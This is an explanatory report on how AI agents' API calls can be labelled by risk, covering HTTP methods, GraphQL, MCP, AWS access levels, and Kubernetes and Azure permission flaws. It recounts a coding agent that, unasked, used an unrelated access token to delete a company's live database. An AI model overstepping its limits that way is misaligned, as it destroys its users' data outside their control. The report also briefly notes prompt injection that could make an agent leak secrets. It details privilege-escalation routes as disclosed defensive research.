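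The developer could also state directly whether an operation is safe. W3C's *Safe interactions* notes that a draft of WSDL 2.0, an older language for describing web services, gave each operation a "safety" property. OpenAPI 3.0.1 has no such field, so a labeller has to infer the answer from the method and the text. A safety field wouldn't reveal effects that the developer had overlooked, but Backpack's developers could have used one to mark their delete links as unsafe, since they knew the links deleted pages.

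## When is a POST request harmless?

A POST request is harmless when the server only uses it to look up or compute something, and the response discloses nothing it shouldn't. Such requests are common, because many APIs use POST for some or all of their reads. A rule that labels every POST request consequential will raise a false alarm for each harmless one. In several popular API designs, which use POST for both reading and deleting a record, the rule also gives the two actions the same label.

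### Searches that don't fit in an address

The usual way to search over HTTP is a GET request with the search terms in the address. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026), in *The HTTP QUERY Method*, describe three problems with this. A long search may exceed a size limit that the client doesn't know about, because a request can pass through many separately run systems. Some kinds of data are inefficient to encode in an address. Addresses are also more likely than request bodies to end up in logs, which is a privacy problem if a nurse is searching for a patient by name.

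Many developers therefore put the search in the body of a POST request. In the staff directory, POST /users/search might carry a filter for everyone who has joined the Leeds office since March. Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, takes complex searches this way, according to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026). Other POST requests only calculate something, such as a delivery price.

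Reschke and colleagues point out that you can't tell a POST request only reads unless you know the particular server. A labeller can look for words like "search" or "preview" in the path, but a wrong match removes a warning. This makes it riskier than looking for "delete" in the path of a GET request, where a wrong match adds a needless prompt. For example, POST /search-index/reset contains "search" but might wipe the index.

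### One address for reading and deleting

GraphQL is a language in which a client describes exactly what it wants from an API. A GraphQL service usually has a single address, and the client sends it a short document. If the document reads data, it is a query, and if it changes data, it is a mutation. Here are two requests that a GraphQL version of the staff directory might receive:

```
POST /graphql
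{"query": "query { user(id: 17) { name } }"}

POST /graphql
{"query": "mutation { deleteUser(id: 17) { name } }"}
```

The first request looks up a colleague's name and the second deletes her account. Both have the same method and address, so an OpenAPI document would list them as one operation, and any label based on the method must be the same for both.

GraphQL is designed to work this way. Under its draft standard for HTTP, servers must accept POST and must not require different URLs for queries and mutations. They may also accept GET, but must refuse to run a mutation sent that way. GET is therefore a good sign that a GraphQL request only reads data, but a POST request could be either a query or a mutation. Many reads will use POST because some servers don't accept GET and, as GraphQL's *Serving over HTTP* notes, long queries can exceed URL length limits.

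The missing information is in the body, but a script has to parse the document to find it. Both bodies above have a field named "query", a name the draft standard calls misleading, so a script that searched for that word would mistake the deletion for a read. A real query can also omit the word and start with a curly bracket. If a document contains several operations, another field selects the one to run. Some services store documents in advance and let the client send only a short identifier, so a checker would need the service's list of stored documents to find out what the request does.

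Even a script that parses the document correctly can determine only whether the developer classed the operation as a read or a change. Correcting a typo and deleting an account are both mutations, so the mutation's name, such as deleteUser, is often a better clue to how much caution it needs.

### The PocketOS deletion

In 2026, a coding agent used one GraphQL request to delete the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, has confirmed what happened. Its account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the request, a POST to Railway's GraphQL address with a mutation named volumeDelete in the body.

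Other details come from PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane. He identified the agent as Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the deletion caused a 30-hour outage. In Crane's account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credentials problem. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and found an unrelated access token that let it do so. Abdelwahab confirms that nobody had told the agent to delete a database and that the token gave access to the whole account.

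A rule that flagged every POST request would have flagged this one, but it would also have flagged every lookup that an agent sent to the same address by POST. The user would have seen the same kind of warning for checking a volume as for deleting it. A rule that looked for mutations, or for "delete" in their names, would have separated the two. The rule would also have had to inspect the outgoing request. Abdelwahab shows the request as a terminal command, and a label on a list of API tools has no effect if the agent bypasses the list.

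None of these rules would have shown whether the deletion could be undone. Customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. Crane said the backups were gone too. According to Abdelwahab, they only looked unavailable, and Railway recovered all the data. Railway then gave API deletions the same 48-hour delay, so someone who sent a request with the same method, address and body a week later could have undone it.

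### Calls that name a procedure

In a remote procedure call, one program asks another to run a named procedure, much as it would run a function of its own. Systems built this way often use HTTP only to carry the messages and send them all by POST.

JSON-RPC, a simple format for these calls, puts the procedure's name in the body, in a field also named "method". The Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses this format. When an agent's software connects to an MCP server over the web, it sends its messages by POST to a single address, even when it is only requesting the list of available tools. To use any tool, the software sends the JSON-RPC method "tools/call" with the tool's name as a parameter. A tool that reads a calendar and one that empties it therefore share both the HTTP method and the JSON-RPC method. If the server runs on the user's computer, there may be no HTTP method at all. A labeller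 has to use the tool's name, its description and any annotations the server supplies.

gRPC, a system that Google developed, also sends every call by POST, but the path contains the names of the service and the procedure. In the example in gRPC's specification, the path ends in "PublisherService/CreateTopic". A labeller can therefore tell the procedures apart without opening the body. Developers can also set an option named idempotency_level for each procedure. Google Cloud's reference lists three values: the procedure has no side effects, it is idempotent but may have side effects, or its idempotency is unknown. A labeller should treat "unknown" as missing information, because many procedures with that value may only read.

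Connect, a related system, can use this option to choose the HTTP method. According to Connect's *Get Requests and Caching*, a client can use GET to call a procedure without side effects, but only if the client's developer has turned the feature on. All other calls use POST. One program may therefore send a lookup by GET while another sends the same lookup by POST, and a rule based on the method would label the two requests differently.

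AWS describes its APIs in a modelling language called Smithy. Under Smithy's *AWS JSON 1.0 protocol*, every request is a POST to the address "/", with the operation's name in a header. The *AWS EC2 query protocol*, used by EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, has the same method and address but puts the operation's name in the body. Requests to list a company's machines (DescribeInstances) and to permanently delete them (TerminateInstances) therefore both arrive as POST /.

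On some AWS services, GET is no more reliable than POST as a sign of whether a request is harmless. Smithy's *AWS query protocol*, which AWS has deprecated for new services, lets clients use either method for its operations. AWS's instructions for its queue service include a GET request that adds a message to a queue.

### Markings that replace the method

Smithy's *Behavior traits* defines two markings that a developer can put on an operation, "readonly" and "idempotent", which correspond to HTTP's safe and idempotent properties. Smithy's *HTTP bindings* states that the HTTP method does not affect either property.

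AWS publishes the Smithy models of its services, so a script can use the operation name in a request to look up that operation's traits. These traits are separate from the access levels AWS gives permissions. Smithy also lets a developer reserve a field for a unique token, which the server uses to recognise and discard repeated requests. An agent that retries a POST after a lost connection can then avoid creating a second virtual machine by sending the same token.

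The table shows where a labeller can look in each design.

| Design | Method for reads | Where the operation's name is | Sign that the operation only reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search endpoint | Often POST | Path | The path or the written description |
| GraphQL | POST, sometimes GET | Body | The operation type is "query" |
| MCP over the web | POST | Body | A read-only tool annotation |
| gRPC | POST | Path | idempotency_level means "no side effects" |
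| AWS JSON | POST | Header | The "readonly" trait in the Smithy model |
| AWS query | POST, sometimes GET | Body or address | The "readonly" trait in the Smithy model |

These signs are more useful than POST, but developers apply them to their own software and can mark an operation wrongly or forget to mark it. Like GET, they also don't show whether a read discloses anything sensitive.

### A safe method with a body

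In June 2026, the IETF published RFC 10008, which adds QUERY, an HTTP method for read requests that need a body. InfoQ describes it as the first new standard HTTP method since PATCH in 2010. The search of the staff directory could become QUERY /users, with the filter still in the body. Unlike POST, QUERY is defined as safe and idempotent, so a client can retry it automatically and a cache can reuse the response.

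An agent's software can check whether a server supports QUERY by sending an OPTIONS request for the methods available at an address. It can also try a QUERY request, since a server that doesn't support the method can reject it with an error. That error is an advantage over putting a body in a GET request, a workaround that some developers use. In a discussion that InfoQ quotes, one developer warned that a system between the client and the server may drop the body without reporting an error.

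Only some software supports QUERY so far. In September 2026, InfoQ reported that a basic HTTP library for the Rust programming language had added it, while several other projects, including Microsoft's .NET, were tracking it. InfoQ expects adoption to take years. Existing searches that use POST will also keep using it until developers change their APIs.

Labelling rules will need to change too. A rule that exempts only GET, like the default in ChatGPT's custom actions, would treat a QUERY request as consequential, even though QUERY is defined as read-only, just as GET is. Exempting QUERY as well would fix this, but that exemption would have the same weaknesses as the one for GET.

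### The cost of asking too often

Suppose an agent is tidying a staff directory through GraphQL and sends 40 POST requests, of which 38 are lookups and two are deletions. A rule that flags every POST request will interrupt the user 40 times. At five seconds each, the 38 false alarms take up just over three minutes of the user's time.

The greater harm is to the user's attention. If users caught 90% of mistaken deletions when the agent asked only about deletions, but 30% when those prompts came among 38 pointless ones, the share of mistakes that got through would rise from 10% to 70%. These figures are invented, but they show how a rule that flags every deletion can still protect users badly.

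It is less certain how quickly people start approving by habit. Chen and colleagues warn that people do this, but they draw on older research on alarm fatigue, which can't show how many needless prompts it takes before someone stops reading an agent's requests. A high approval rate wouldn't show this either, because in the example a careful user would approve all 38 lookups, and so would a user who never read a prompt. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to include known mistakes among the prompts and count how many of them each user rejected.

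Users may also turn off the prompts. If the agent's software offers to stop asking about an operation, someone who has just approved 20 lookups in a row has good reason to accept. But on a GraphQL service, lookups and deletions are both POST /graphql, so accepting also lets the agent delete accounts without asking.

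## What do AWS access levels say about an action, and what do they miss?

Many AWS services receive every request as a POST to the same address, so the HTTP method can't distinguish riskier requests from safer ones. Access levels can do better because AWS assigns them to individual permissions. Under AWS's definitions, permission to list a company's virtual machines is List, and permission to terminate them is Write.

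AWS calls a permission such as s3:GetObject an IAM action, after its Identity and Access Management system. The "s3" refers to S3, AWS's file storage service.

### The five levels

AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* defines the levels in the table below. In the examples, a bucket is a container for files in S3. A role is an identity with its own permissions that a person or program can take on. A tag is a short note that a customer attaches to a resource, such as "team: payroll".

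| Level | What the action allows | AWS's examples |
|---|---|---|
| List | See which resources exist, but not what is in them | s3:ListBucket |
| Read | See the contents and attributes of resources, but not edit them | s3:GetObject, s3:GetBucketLocation |
| Tagging | Change tags and nothing else | iam:TagRole, iam:UntagRole |
| Write | Create, delete or modify resources | s3:CreateBucket, s3:DeleteBucket, s3:PutObject |
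| Permissions management | Control who has access to what | s3:PutBucketPolicy, s3:DeleteBucketPolicy |

The levels mainly show whether an action changes anything, which is the first of the four questions. List and Read actions don't, and the other three kinds do. The Permissions management level also hints at severity, because a mistake about who has access can let other people do further harm. No level shows whether an action can be undone. For example, AWS lists both creating a bucket and deleting one as Write actions.

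### Why AWS made them

In AWS, a policy is a document that lists what an account may do. Policies can be long, so AWS offers a summary that groups the permitted actions by access level. For EC2, the virtual machine service, a summary might read "Full: List, Read" and "Limited: Write". This means the policy allows every List and Read action and at least one, but not all, of the Write actions. AWS advises customers to restrict or regularly monitor policies that include permissions management.

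Policy Sentry, an open-source tool from Salesforce, uses AWS access levels to write policies. A developer asks for, say, Read access to one bucket, and the tool finds the matching actions and produces the policy. Policy Sentry's *Writing Secure Policies based on Resource Constraints and Access Levels* argues that developers shouldn't have to understand the complexities of IAM to do this.

Both uses concern what an account could do in the future. A manager who sees "Limited: Write" in a summary learns that the account can change something, and can open the full policy to find out what. A risk label has to describe what an agent is about to do, and often nobody looks beyond the label. If the agent's software asks for confirmation of every Write action in the same words, the user can't tell from the level whether the agent is about to rename a colleague's account or delete it.

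### The machine-readable properties

The files that AWS publishes for scripts describe each action with four true-or-false properties rather than the five level names. These properties, added in June 2025, are IsList, IsWrite, IsTaggingOnly and IsPermissionManagement, and several can be true at once. There is no IsRead, so an action with all four set to false is a read. AWS gives s3:GetObject as an example.

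AWS's tables for human readers now combine levels in the same way. They list TagRole as "Tagging, Write" and PutBucketPolicy as "Permissions management, Write". A script that looks for cells containing exactly "Write" would skip every permissions management action, though its developer probably wanted to include them.

A newer version of the documentation, AWS's *Simplified Amazon Web Services service information for programmatic access*, adds a fifth property, IsDataPlane. It is true if an action works on the data inside a resource, and false if the action creates, configures or manages the resource itself. Together with IsWrite, it sorts actions into four groups:

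| | Only reads | Can change something |
|---|---|---|
| **Settings and resources** | s3:GetBucketPolicy | s3:CreateBucket |
| **Data inside them** | s3:GetObject | s3:DeleteObject |

Scripts also have to identify reads differently now that IsDataPlane has been added. An older script that counts an action as a read only if every property is false would miss GetObject, because its IsDataPlane value is true.

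AWS derives the IsDataPlane property from the categories used by CloudTrail, the service that records activity in a customer's account. An action has the property only if at least one operation that uses it has a CloudTrail category, and AWS describes the remaining actions as not classified yet. A labeller should treat a missing value as unknown, because a script that reads it as false would misclassify some actions that access data as actions on settings.

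By default, CloudTrail doesn't log data events, such as reading or deleting a file in S3, and AWS may charge extra for recording them. A company that hasn't turned on this logging may struggle to work out afterwards which files an agent opened or deleted.

Google Cloud also classifies its permissions, giving each one the type ADMIN_READ, ADMIN_WRITE, DATA_READ or DATA_WRITE to determine which audit log records its use. These types roughly match the four groups in the table, but none is equivalent to permissions management, so changing who can open a bucket is ADMIN_WRITE, just like creating one.

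### From a permission to a tool call

AWS assigns access levels to permissions, but agents call operations, so a labeller needs to know which permissions each operation uses. AWS began publishing this mapping in November 2025, although it doesn't yet cover all services (AWS, 2025).

According to AWS's *Required permissions for Amazon S3 API operations*, some S3 operations involve several permissions, and some permissions apply to several operations. AWS's *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon S3* lists six permissions for PutObject, the operation that uploads a file. Four have only the level Write, one also has Tagging, and one, PutObjectAcl, also has Permissions management. PutObjectAcl applies when the upload sets who can open the file.

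Checking whether an upload call's arguments set any access rules gives a better label than assigning one level to the whole operation, but it means labelling each tool call separately. If the operation inherits the most serious level on its list of permissions, every upload counts as permissions management. So does every file deletion, because DeleteObject is listed with a permission for overriding retention rules. Most of these would be false alarms. If the operation instead inherits the level of the permission with the same name, an upload that makes a confidential file public is labelled an ordinary Write.

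Labelling an operation by its permission can also hide what the operation does. DeleteBucketEncryption removes a bucket's encryption settings, but it requires the permission PutEncryptionConfiguration, which also covers adding them. A labeller who kept only the permission's name and level would not see the word "delete".

### Reading and changing in the IAM table

IAM is also an AWS service of its own, through which customers manage users, groups, roles and policies. It is a good place to test the levels because mistakes there can affect everything else in the account. In July 2026, AWS's reference table for IAM listed 187 actions:

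| Access level | Number of actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| List | 40 | ListUsers |
| Read | 35 | GetUser |
| Tagging, Write | 16 | TagUser |
| Write only | 73 | CreateUser |
| Permissions management, Write | 23 | AttachUserPolicy |

The access levels separate reading from changing well. All 75 List and Read actions have names that begin with Get, List, Generate or Simulate, and none of the other 112 do. Generating a report is the closest any of the 75 comes to making a change. An agent managing users that had to ask before any action except List and Read would therefore ask before every change in the table.

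The best argument for the levels is that AWS uses the same five for all its services, and they distinguish reads from changes even where every request is a POST. They can't simply follow the HTTP method, as Kubernetes permissions largely do. One of the levels, permissions management, also covers many of the actions that deserve the most care. In S3, it includes changing a bucket's policy and removing the block on public access, either of which could expose a company's files.

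The S3 table gives AllowVendedLogDeliveryForResource the level Read, but describes it as permission to configure where a bucket's access logs go. Configuring something is normally a change, so the label seems to miss a risk, though probably a minor one.

### Access changes labelled as ordinary writes

The Permissions management level is less reliable within IAM. According to AWS's definition, most IAM actions have this level, but only 23 of the 187 do, which is about a fifth of the IAM actions that change something. All 23 have "Policy" or "PermissionsBoundary" in their names. (A permissions boundary is a policy that limits what a user or role can ever be allowed to do.) So the level seems to mark actions that edit policies, while many other actions that change someone's access are labeled only as Write.

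| Action | What it allows | Access level |
|---|---|---|
| CreateAccessKey | Create a key with which a program can act as a particular user | Write |
| AddUserToGroup | Add a user to a group, whose permissions the user then has | Write |
| PassRole | Give a role to an AWS service, which can then use its permissions | Write |
| DeactivateMFADevice | Remove a device that a user needs as a second login check | Write |
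| AcceptDelegationRequest | Grant temporary access that someone has requested | Write |
| UpdateAccountPasswordPolicy | Change the rules for users' passwords | Write |
| DeleteAccountPasswordPolicy | Delete the rules for users' passwords | Permissions management, Write |
| CreatePolicy | Create a policy, which has no effect until someone attaches it | Permissions management, Write |

The first row is hard to reconcile with AWS's documentation, which says IsPermissionManagement covers changes to "IAM permissions or access credentials", since an access key is a credential. The table has 22 actions for managing login credentials such as passwords, access keys and second-factor devices, and all 22 are labeled only Write. AWS warns that its tables and machine-readable files may differ, so the files could conceivably label some of these actions correctly.

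The two password policy actions are even harder to explain. Updating the policy could weaken password requirements about as much as deleting it, and a rule based on the word "Policy" would have matched both.

How much this matters depends on how people use the levels. An agent that asks before every change will ask about all eight actions in the table. But suppose a company lets users approve Write actions themselves and sends permissions management actions to a security team. The security team would review a new policy that isn't yet attached to anyone, while a user could add a colleague to the administrators' group without that review. An administrator who followed AWS's advice and monitored only policies with permissions management could also miss one that allows its holder to create access keys.

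Some security tools correct for this. Datadog, a monitoring company, warns customers about any policy that lets a user create access keys for everyone in the account. It rates the problem as medium severity and recommends limiting the permission to the user who needs it. The same action is much less worrying if the policy covers only one test user, but its access level would be the same. According to NewReleases' *github salesforce/policy_sentry 0.5.0*, an early version of Policy Sentry addressed a more general problem by adding a file of corrected levels, so that the tool no longer depended on "incorrect AWS documentation".

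PassRole causes a different problem, because an agent can't call it directly. AWS checks it as part of other operations, such as setting up a bucket to copy its files elsewhere. A labeller won't find PassRole in a list of operations, and has to use the mapping to see which operations involve passing a role.

### One level, very different consequences

Even correctly assigned access levels group together actions with very different consequences. In IAM, the Write level includes both editing a role's description and deleting a user.

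The Write level also includes both changes that are easy to undo and changes that are permanent. UpdateAccessKey can switch a key off, and DeleteAccessKey removes it. Both stop any program that relies on the key from working. Someone can switch a disabled key back on in seconds, but the owner of a deleted key has to create a new one and install it wherever the old one was used. An agent that isn't sure whether a key is still needed should therefore disable it rather than delete it, but the access level doesn't help it choose because both actions are labeled Write.

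In S3, an action's name can be misleading as well. DeleteBucket only deletes a bucket that is already empty, though its name sounds drastic. DeleteObject removes a single file, but if the bucket keeps old versions, S3 hides the file and someone can restore it. DeleteObjectVersion permanently removes one of those versions, but it has the same access level, Write, as the other two actions.

BypassGovernanceRetention is a partial exception. Companies can set S3 to keep certain files for a fixed period, for example because they may need them as evidence. This permission lets its holder override one kind of retention setting and delete a file early. AWS lists it as both Write and permissions management, so a labeller who looks at all the properties will notice it, but a script that checks only IsWrite will group it with creating a bucket.

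Read covers an equally wide range of actions, from finding out which region a bucket is in to retrieving a password. Companies use AWS Secrets Manager to store passwords and keys for their programs. AWS assigns the Read level to GetSecretValue, which returns a stored secret, and to BatchGetSecretValue, which can return several at once. Both fit the definition of Read because neither edits anything.

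For an agent, these reads are a serious risk that access levels miss. Once an agent has retrieved a database password, the password is in the text the model works from and may also end up in a log of the conversation. An attacker could then get the agent to send the password out by hiding instructions in a web page it reads. The company can't undo the disclosure, and changing the password only helps if the company finds out in time.

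Other reads are less obviously sensitive. GetAccountAuthorizationDetails returns details of all the users, groups, roles and policies in an account and how they relate. An administrator may need this for a routine review, but it would also show an intruder which users are worth targeting. List actions can disclose sensitive information too, because a file name like "Leeds-redundancies-draft.pdf" suggests that job cuts may be planned in Leeds.

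AWS identifies sensitive services separately from its access levels. Its *Policy evaluation guidelines* names six security-sensitive services, including IAM, Secrets Manager and the Key Management Service, which handles encryption keys, and advises that policies for them allow only what the work requires. A labeller could combine this list with the levels and treat a Read in Secrets Manager differently from a Read elsewhere. That would catch GetSecretValue but also raise some false alarms, such as when an agent looks up a user's creation date in IAM. It would still miss customer records in an ordinary S3 bucket, because S3 isn't one of the six.

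### Tags and network rules

Changing a tag is often harmless, for example when a company uses tags only to divide its bill between departments. But policies can also depend on tags. An example policy from AWS lets an account look up a secret's details only if the secret has a particular tag. Permission for many IAM actions, including deleting a role, can also depend on the role's tags.

Suppose a payroll program can read only secrets tagged "team: payroll". An agent tidying up tags could cut off the program's access to a secret by changing its tag to "dept: payroll", or give the program unintended access by adding "team: payroll" to the wrong secret. AWS classifies both changes as Tagging, the same level it gives to changing a tag used only for billing.

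A labeller can't tell from an action's name whether changing a tag will change anyone's access. That depends on the customer's own policies, which a script could search for conditions that mention tags. If there are none, changing a tag can't change anyone's access through those policies. The resulting label would apply to only one account and would need updating whenever someone edited a policy.

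AWS's definition of permissions management excludes network rules. A security group is a set of rules about which network traffic can reach a machine. An agent that edits one could open a company's internal database to connections from the whole internet, and AWS would classify that edit as an ordinary Write.

The exclusion makes sense in a policy summary, where the level describes what people and programs are permitted to do. Someone who can reach the database over the network usually still needs a password. But the exclusion is unhelpful in a risk label, because opening the network removes one of the protections around the data. An agent's user would want to know about that as much as about a new policy.

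### Labels from outside AWS

The community-run website aws.permissions.cloud adds tags of its own to fill some of these gaps. They have nothing to do with the tags that customers attach to resources. The site uses them to mark managed policies, which are ready-made policies that AWS maintains, and the actions that those policies allow. Four of them concern risk:

| Tag | The action could... | Why the access level isn't enough |
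|---|---|---|
| Credentials exposure | Return credentials in its response | The levels don't distinguish a password from any other response |
| Data access | Return data from an AWS data store | Read covers settings as well as stored data |
| Resource exposure | Make AWS resources public | Permissions management covers restricting access as well as widening it |
| Possible privesc | Lead to privilege escalation | Some actions that can increase someone's access are Write only |

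Privilege escalation means an account gains more power than its owner intended. An action that makes escalation possible may be harmless in one account and dangerous in another, depending on what else the account can do. This is a good reason to mark whole policies as well as single actions.

The credentials tag applies to both actions that read data and actions that change it. GetSecretValue fits the tag's definition, and so does CreateAccessKey, because its response contains the new key. An agent that creates a key for a colleague therefore receives the key. Even if the user approved the change, the agent's software should keep the key out of its logs.

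AWS's IsDataPlane property overlaps with the data access tag but can't replace it. IsDataPlane is also true for deleting a file, which returns no stored data, and for listing the names in a bucket.

The site isn't fully independent of AWS because its data come from *IAM Dataset*, a public collection that automatically copies AWS's reference tables and then corrects some entries. Any uncorrected mistake in AWS's levels will therefore appear on the site too. The site also marks actions that appear in managed policies but not in AWS's reference, and these have no official level for a labeller to use.

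All four tags concern disclosure or access, and none covers destruction. DeleteObjectVersion can permanently erase the only copy of a file without returning any data, exposing any resource or giving anyone new powers, so by these definitions it would get no risk tag.

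## What goes wrong when a permission is derived from the HTTP method?

AWS doesn't derive its access levels from the HTTP method, so a mistake in one doesn't necessarily appear in the other. But Microsoft's Azure and Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across a group of machines, both derive the permission a request needs from its method. If a harmful action uses a method that these systems treat as a read, an account that an administrator meant to be read-only may be able to perform it.

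### From a method to a permission

In Kubernetes, a role pairs verbs with the resources they apply to, so an account might have permission to "get" one kind of object and "delete" another. In Azure, the last part of a permission's name serves as the verb. For example, Microsoft's *Azure permissions for Compute* lists microsoft.app/builders/read, along with versions that end in "write" and "delete".

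The table combines the translations from Kubernetes' documentation and Microsoft's *了解 Azure 角色定义*, a Chinese-language guide to Azure roles.

| HTTP method | Kubernetes verb | Azure suffix |
|---|---|---|
| GET | get (one object), list (a collection) or watch (follow changes) | read |
| POST | create | action |
| PUT | update | write |
| PATCH | patch | write |
| DELETE | delete (one object) or deletecollection | delete |

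In Kubernetes, POST means creating something, while Azure uses it for custom operations such as restarting a virtual machine. Azure's "write" permission covers both creating and updating.

A fixed translation from HTTP method to permission covers new kinds of resource without anyone having to classify them, which helps in Kubernetes, where customers can define their own. It also makes a role easy to check, since one that contains only get, list and watch ought to be read-only.

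But the translation can't take account of what an operation does. Kubernetes allows or denies a request based on a fixed set of attributes, listed in its authorisation guide. They include the user, the path and the verb, but not the operation's effect.

Kubernetes verbs can also mislead someone who knows AWS. Unlike an AWS List action, "list" in Kubernetes returns the full content of every object in the collection. An account with only "list" permission on stored passwords can therefore read them all.

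### A read permission that runs commands

Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which keep them separate from one another, and groups the containers into pods. Each machine, or node, has a program called the kubelet that starts and monitors its containers. The kubelet has its own API, which includes operations that only return measurements or logs and operations that run commands inside a container.

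Monitoring tools need measurements from the kubelet, and for years a single permission, nodes/proxy, covered almost every kubelet operation. Administrators therefore gave these tools the "get" verb on nodes/proxy and regarded that as read-only access. The blog post *Kubernetes 1.36 quietly buried one of the worst RBAC patterns in production* claims that many security teams put extra controls on create, update and delete but let get, list and watch through as low-risk, which amounts to using the verb as a risk label.

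In January 2026, security researcher Graham Helton showed that "get" permission on nodes/proxy let an account run commands in any pod on any node it could reach. Those pods include the system pods that control the rest, so an intruder who took over a monitoring tool could gain control of the whole group of machines.

This happened because the kubelet chose which permission to check based on the HTTP method that opened the connection, regardless of what the connection was for. Running commands interactively requires a connection on which both sides can keep sending data. Ordinary HTTP is poor at this, so the kubelet supports WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections that must open with an HTTP GET request. The kubelet translated that GET into "get" and, having no separate permission for running commands, checked whether the account had "get" on nodes/proxy, which monitoring accounts did.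 It never checked for "create", the verb that Kubernetes normally requires for running a command.

When Helton tried to run a command with a POST request, the kubelet rejected it because the account lacked the "create" permission. So the same operation needed different permissions depending on how the client connected.

Backpack's developers could have used buttons that sent POST requests instead of delete links. Here the WebSocket standard requires a GET, so even a developer who followed every rule would have sent one. A labeller therefore can't assume that a GET request is harmless just because the developers were careful.

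The commands were also hard to trace because they went straight to the kubelet, bypassing the main Kubernetes server that keeps the audit log. Helton found that the log recorded the permission check but not the command, so an administrator couldn't use it to see what an account had done with its supposedly read-only access.

Helton found 69 Helm charts (packages for installing software on Kubernetes) that mention "get" on nodes/proxy. Helton calls the search a quick one, and some of the charts use the permission only if an administrator turns on a particular feature. The practice was therefore common, but the count doesn't measure how many companies were exposed.

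### The maintainers' reply

Helton reported the problem privately on 1 November 2025. On 23 January 2026 the Kubernetes security team replied that the behaviour was "working as intended" and wouldn't receive a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. The team agreed that nodes/proxy was risky, but thought that requiring both "get" and "create" for certain paths would be brittle and possibly incomplete. It preferred to offer monitoring tools narrower permissions so that they would no longer need nodes/proxy.

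Helton published the findings three days later, along with several objections. Kubernetes 1.35 had already fixed the same fault in the main server, where running a command now always requires "create", whatever the method. A comment in the code calls the earlier behaviour an "unexpected side effect". The kubelet also already matched some paths to their own permissions, so there was a precedent for doing the same for commands.

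The team's worry about missing a case is reasonable. Helton's list of risky kubelet operations includes opening network tunnels into containers, which is missing from the plan for narrower permissions, so a fix that named each risky path could easily have left one out. But an incomplete fix would probably still have been better for existing accounts than none. Helton's strongest point is that if both "get" and "create" allow someone to run commands, the difference between them no longer separates reading from changing.

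On 28 January, two days after the disclosure, the Kubernetes project strengthened the warnings in its documentation. Its page on security risks now states that "get" on nodes/proxy "is not a read-only permission" and advises administrators to avoid granting it. This helps people who read the page, but a script that labels permissions by their verbs will still class this one as a read because its verb is still "get".

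The narrower permissions became generally available in April 2026 with Kubernetes 1.36. According to Kubernetes' announcement, a tool that collects measurements can now have "get" on nodes/metrics and nodes/stats, neither of which allows it to run commands. The nodes/pods permission covers listing the pods on a node. For some operations, the kubelet checks for the narrow permission first and, if the account doesn't have it, then checks for nodes/proxy.

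The fallback keeps older tools working, but upgrading doesn't make existing accounts any safer. Commands still come under nodes/proxy, so an account with "get" on it can run them until someone removes the permission, which has to be done tool by tool. The engineer zwindler, in *nodes/proxy GET*, reports that the storage system Rook-Ceph removed the permission in version 1.19.1, and that the installation package for OpenTelemetry, a monitoring system, switched to nodes/pods for newer versions of Kubernetes. One of Rook-Ceph's accounts had also been able to read every secret in the cluster, and both of these permissions were nominally read-only.

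### How Azure hides secrets from readers

Azure's built-in Reader role has only one permission, "*/read", which covers every operation whose permission ends in "read". Token Security's *Azure's Role Roulette* (2025) counted 9,618 of these. If one of them returned a password, everyone with the Reader role could get it.

Azure's usual solution is to use POST for requests that return secrets. The operation listKeys, which returns the keys to a storage account, changes nothing and has an empty request body, so GET would seem natural. Because it uses POST, its permission ends in "action" instead of "read", and the Reader role doesn't allow it. Microsoft's *Workspace Connections* describes a request that lists the secrets a machine learning workspace uses to connect to other services. That request is also a POST, apparently for the same reason.

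Ariel Simon of Token Security tested how Azure enforces this by sending requests from a read-only account to an address that didn't exist. Azure answered a GET request with a "not found" error, but rejected a POST request to the same address as unauthorised. There was no operation at that address, so the rejection could hardly have depended on what an operation would do.

A rule that labels every POST request as risky would be right about listKeys, because anyone who obtains the keys can use them. But it would be right by accident, since the rule is based on the assumption that POST requests change something, and listKeys only reads the keys. The suffix "action" doesn't identify the risk either, because Azure also uses it for restarting a virtual machine and for searching a company's logs, which is usually routine.

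Deriving permissions from the HTTP method can also block useful work. Customers can put a read-only lock on a storage account to prevent accidental changes. *Read-Only Is a Lie* (Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, 2026) quotes Microsoft's documentation, which explains that the lock stops all POST requests, including listKeys. A program that needs the keys would therefore stop working, even though fetching them changes nothing.

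### Two secrets behind GET requests

Hiding secrets this way depends on every developer remembering to use POST where GET looks correct. Someone apparently forgot, because Simon found a GET request that returned the shared key for a virtual private network (VPN), which companies use to connect their offices to their machines in Azure. Anyone with the Reader role could fetch the key and, depending on how the company had set up its VPN, use it to get into the internal network.

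More people could get the VPN key than the name "Reader" suggests. Simon found ten built-in roles, including Log Analytics Reader, that each seemed to cover one service but also contained "*/read". A company that gave someone the Log Analytics Reader role so they could look at logs also gave them access to the VPN key.

Microsoft rated the key leak as important and paid Simon $7,500. It fixed the leak by keeping the GET request but making it require a new permission ending in "sharedKey/action". Simon thought this was better than switching to POST, because the permission now depends on what the operation returns. Microsoft rated the broad roles as low severity and left them unchanged, but added a note to their documentation.

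Kalendarov and colleagues at the security company Cymulate found a worse GET request in Microsoft Entra Connect Health. This service monitors the connection between a company's own login servers and Microsoft's cloud, using a small program on each server. The request required a permission ending in "credentials/read", and its response contained the secret that the program uses to identify itself. Each request also generated a new secret, which locked out the real program and stopped the monitoring until an administrator registered the program again.

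The permission was misnamed, but people got in because the service had its own list of approved roles, not because of Azure's translation table. The service rejected the researchers' request when they used Azure's Reader role, even though that role's "*/read" matched the permission. It accepted the request when they used Global Reader, a role from Microsoft's separate system for managing a company's users. Microsoft rated the problem as important and confirmed in August 2026 that it had resolved it.

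### Requests inside other requests

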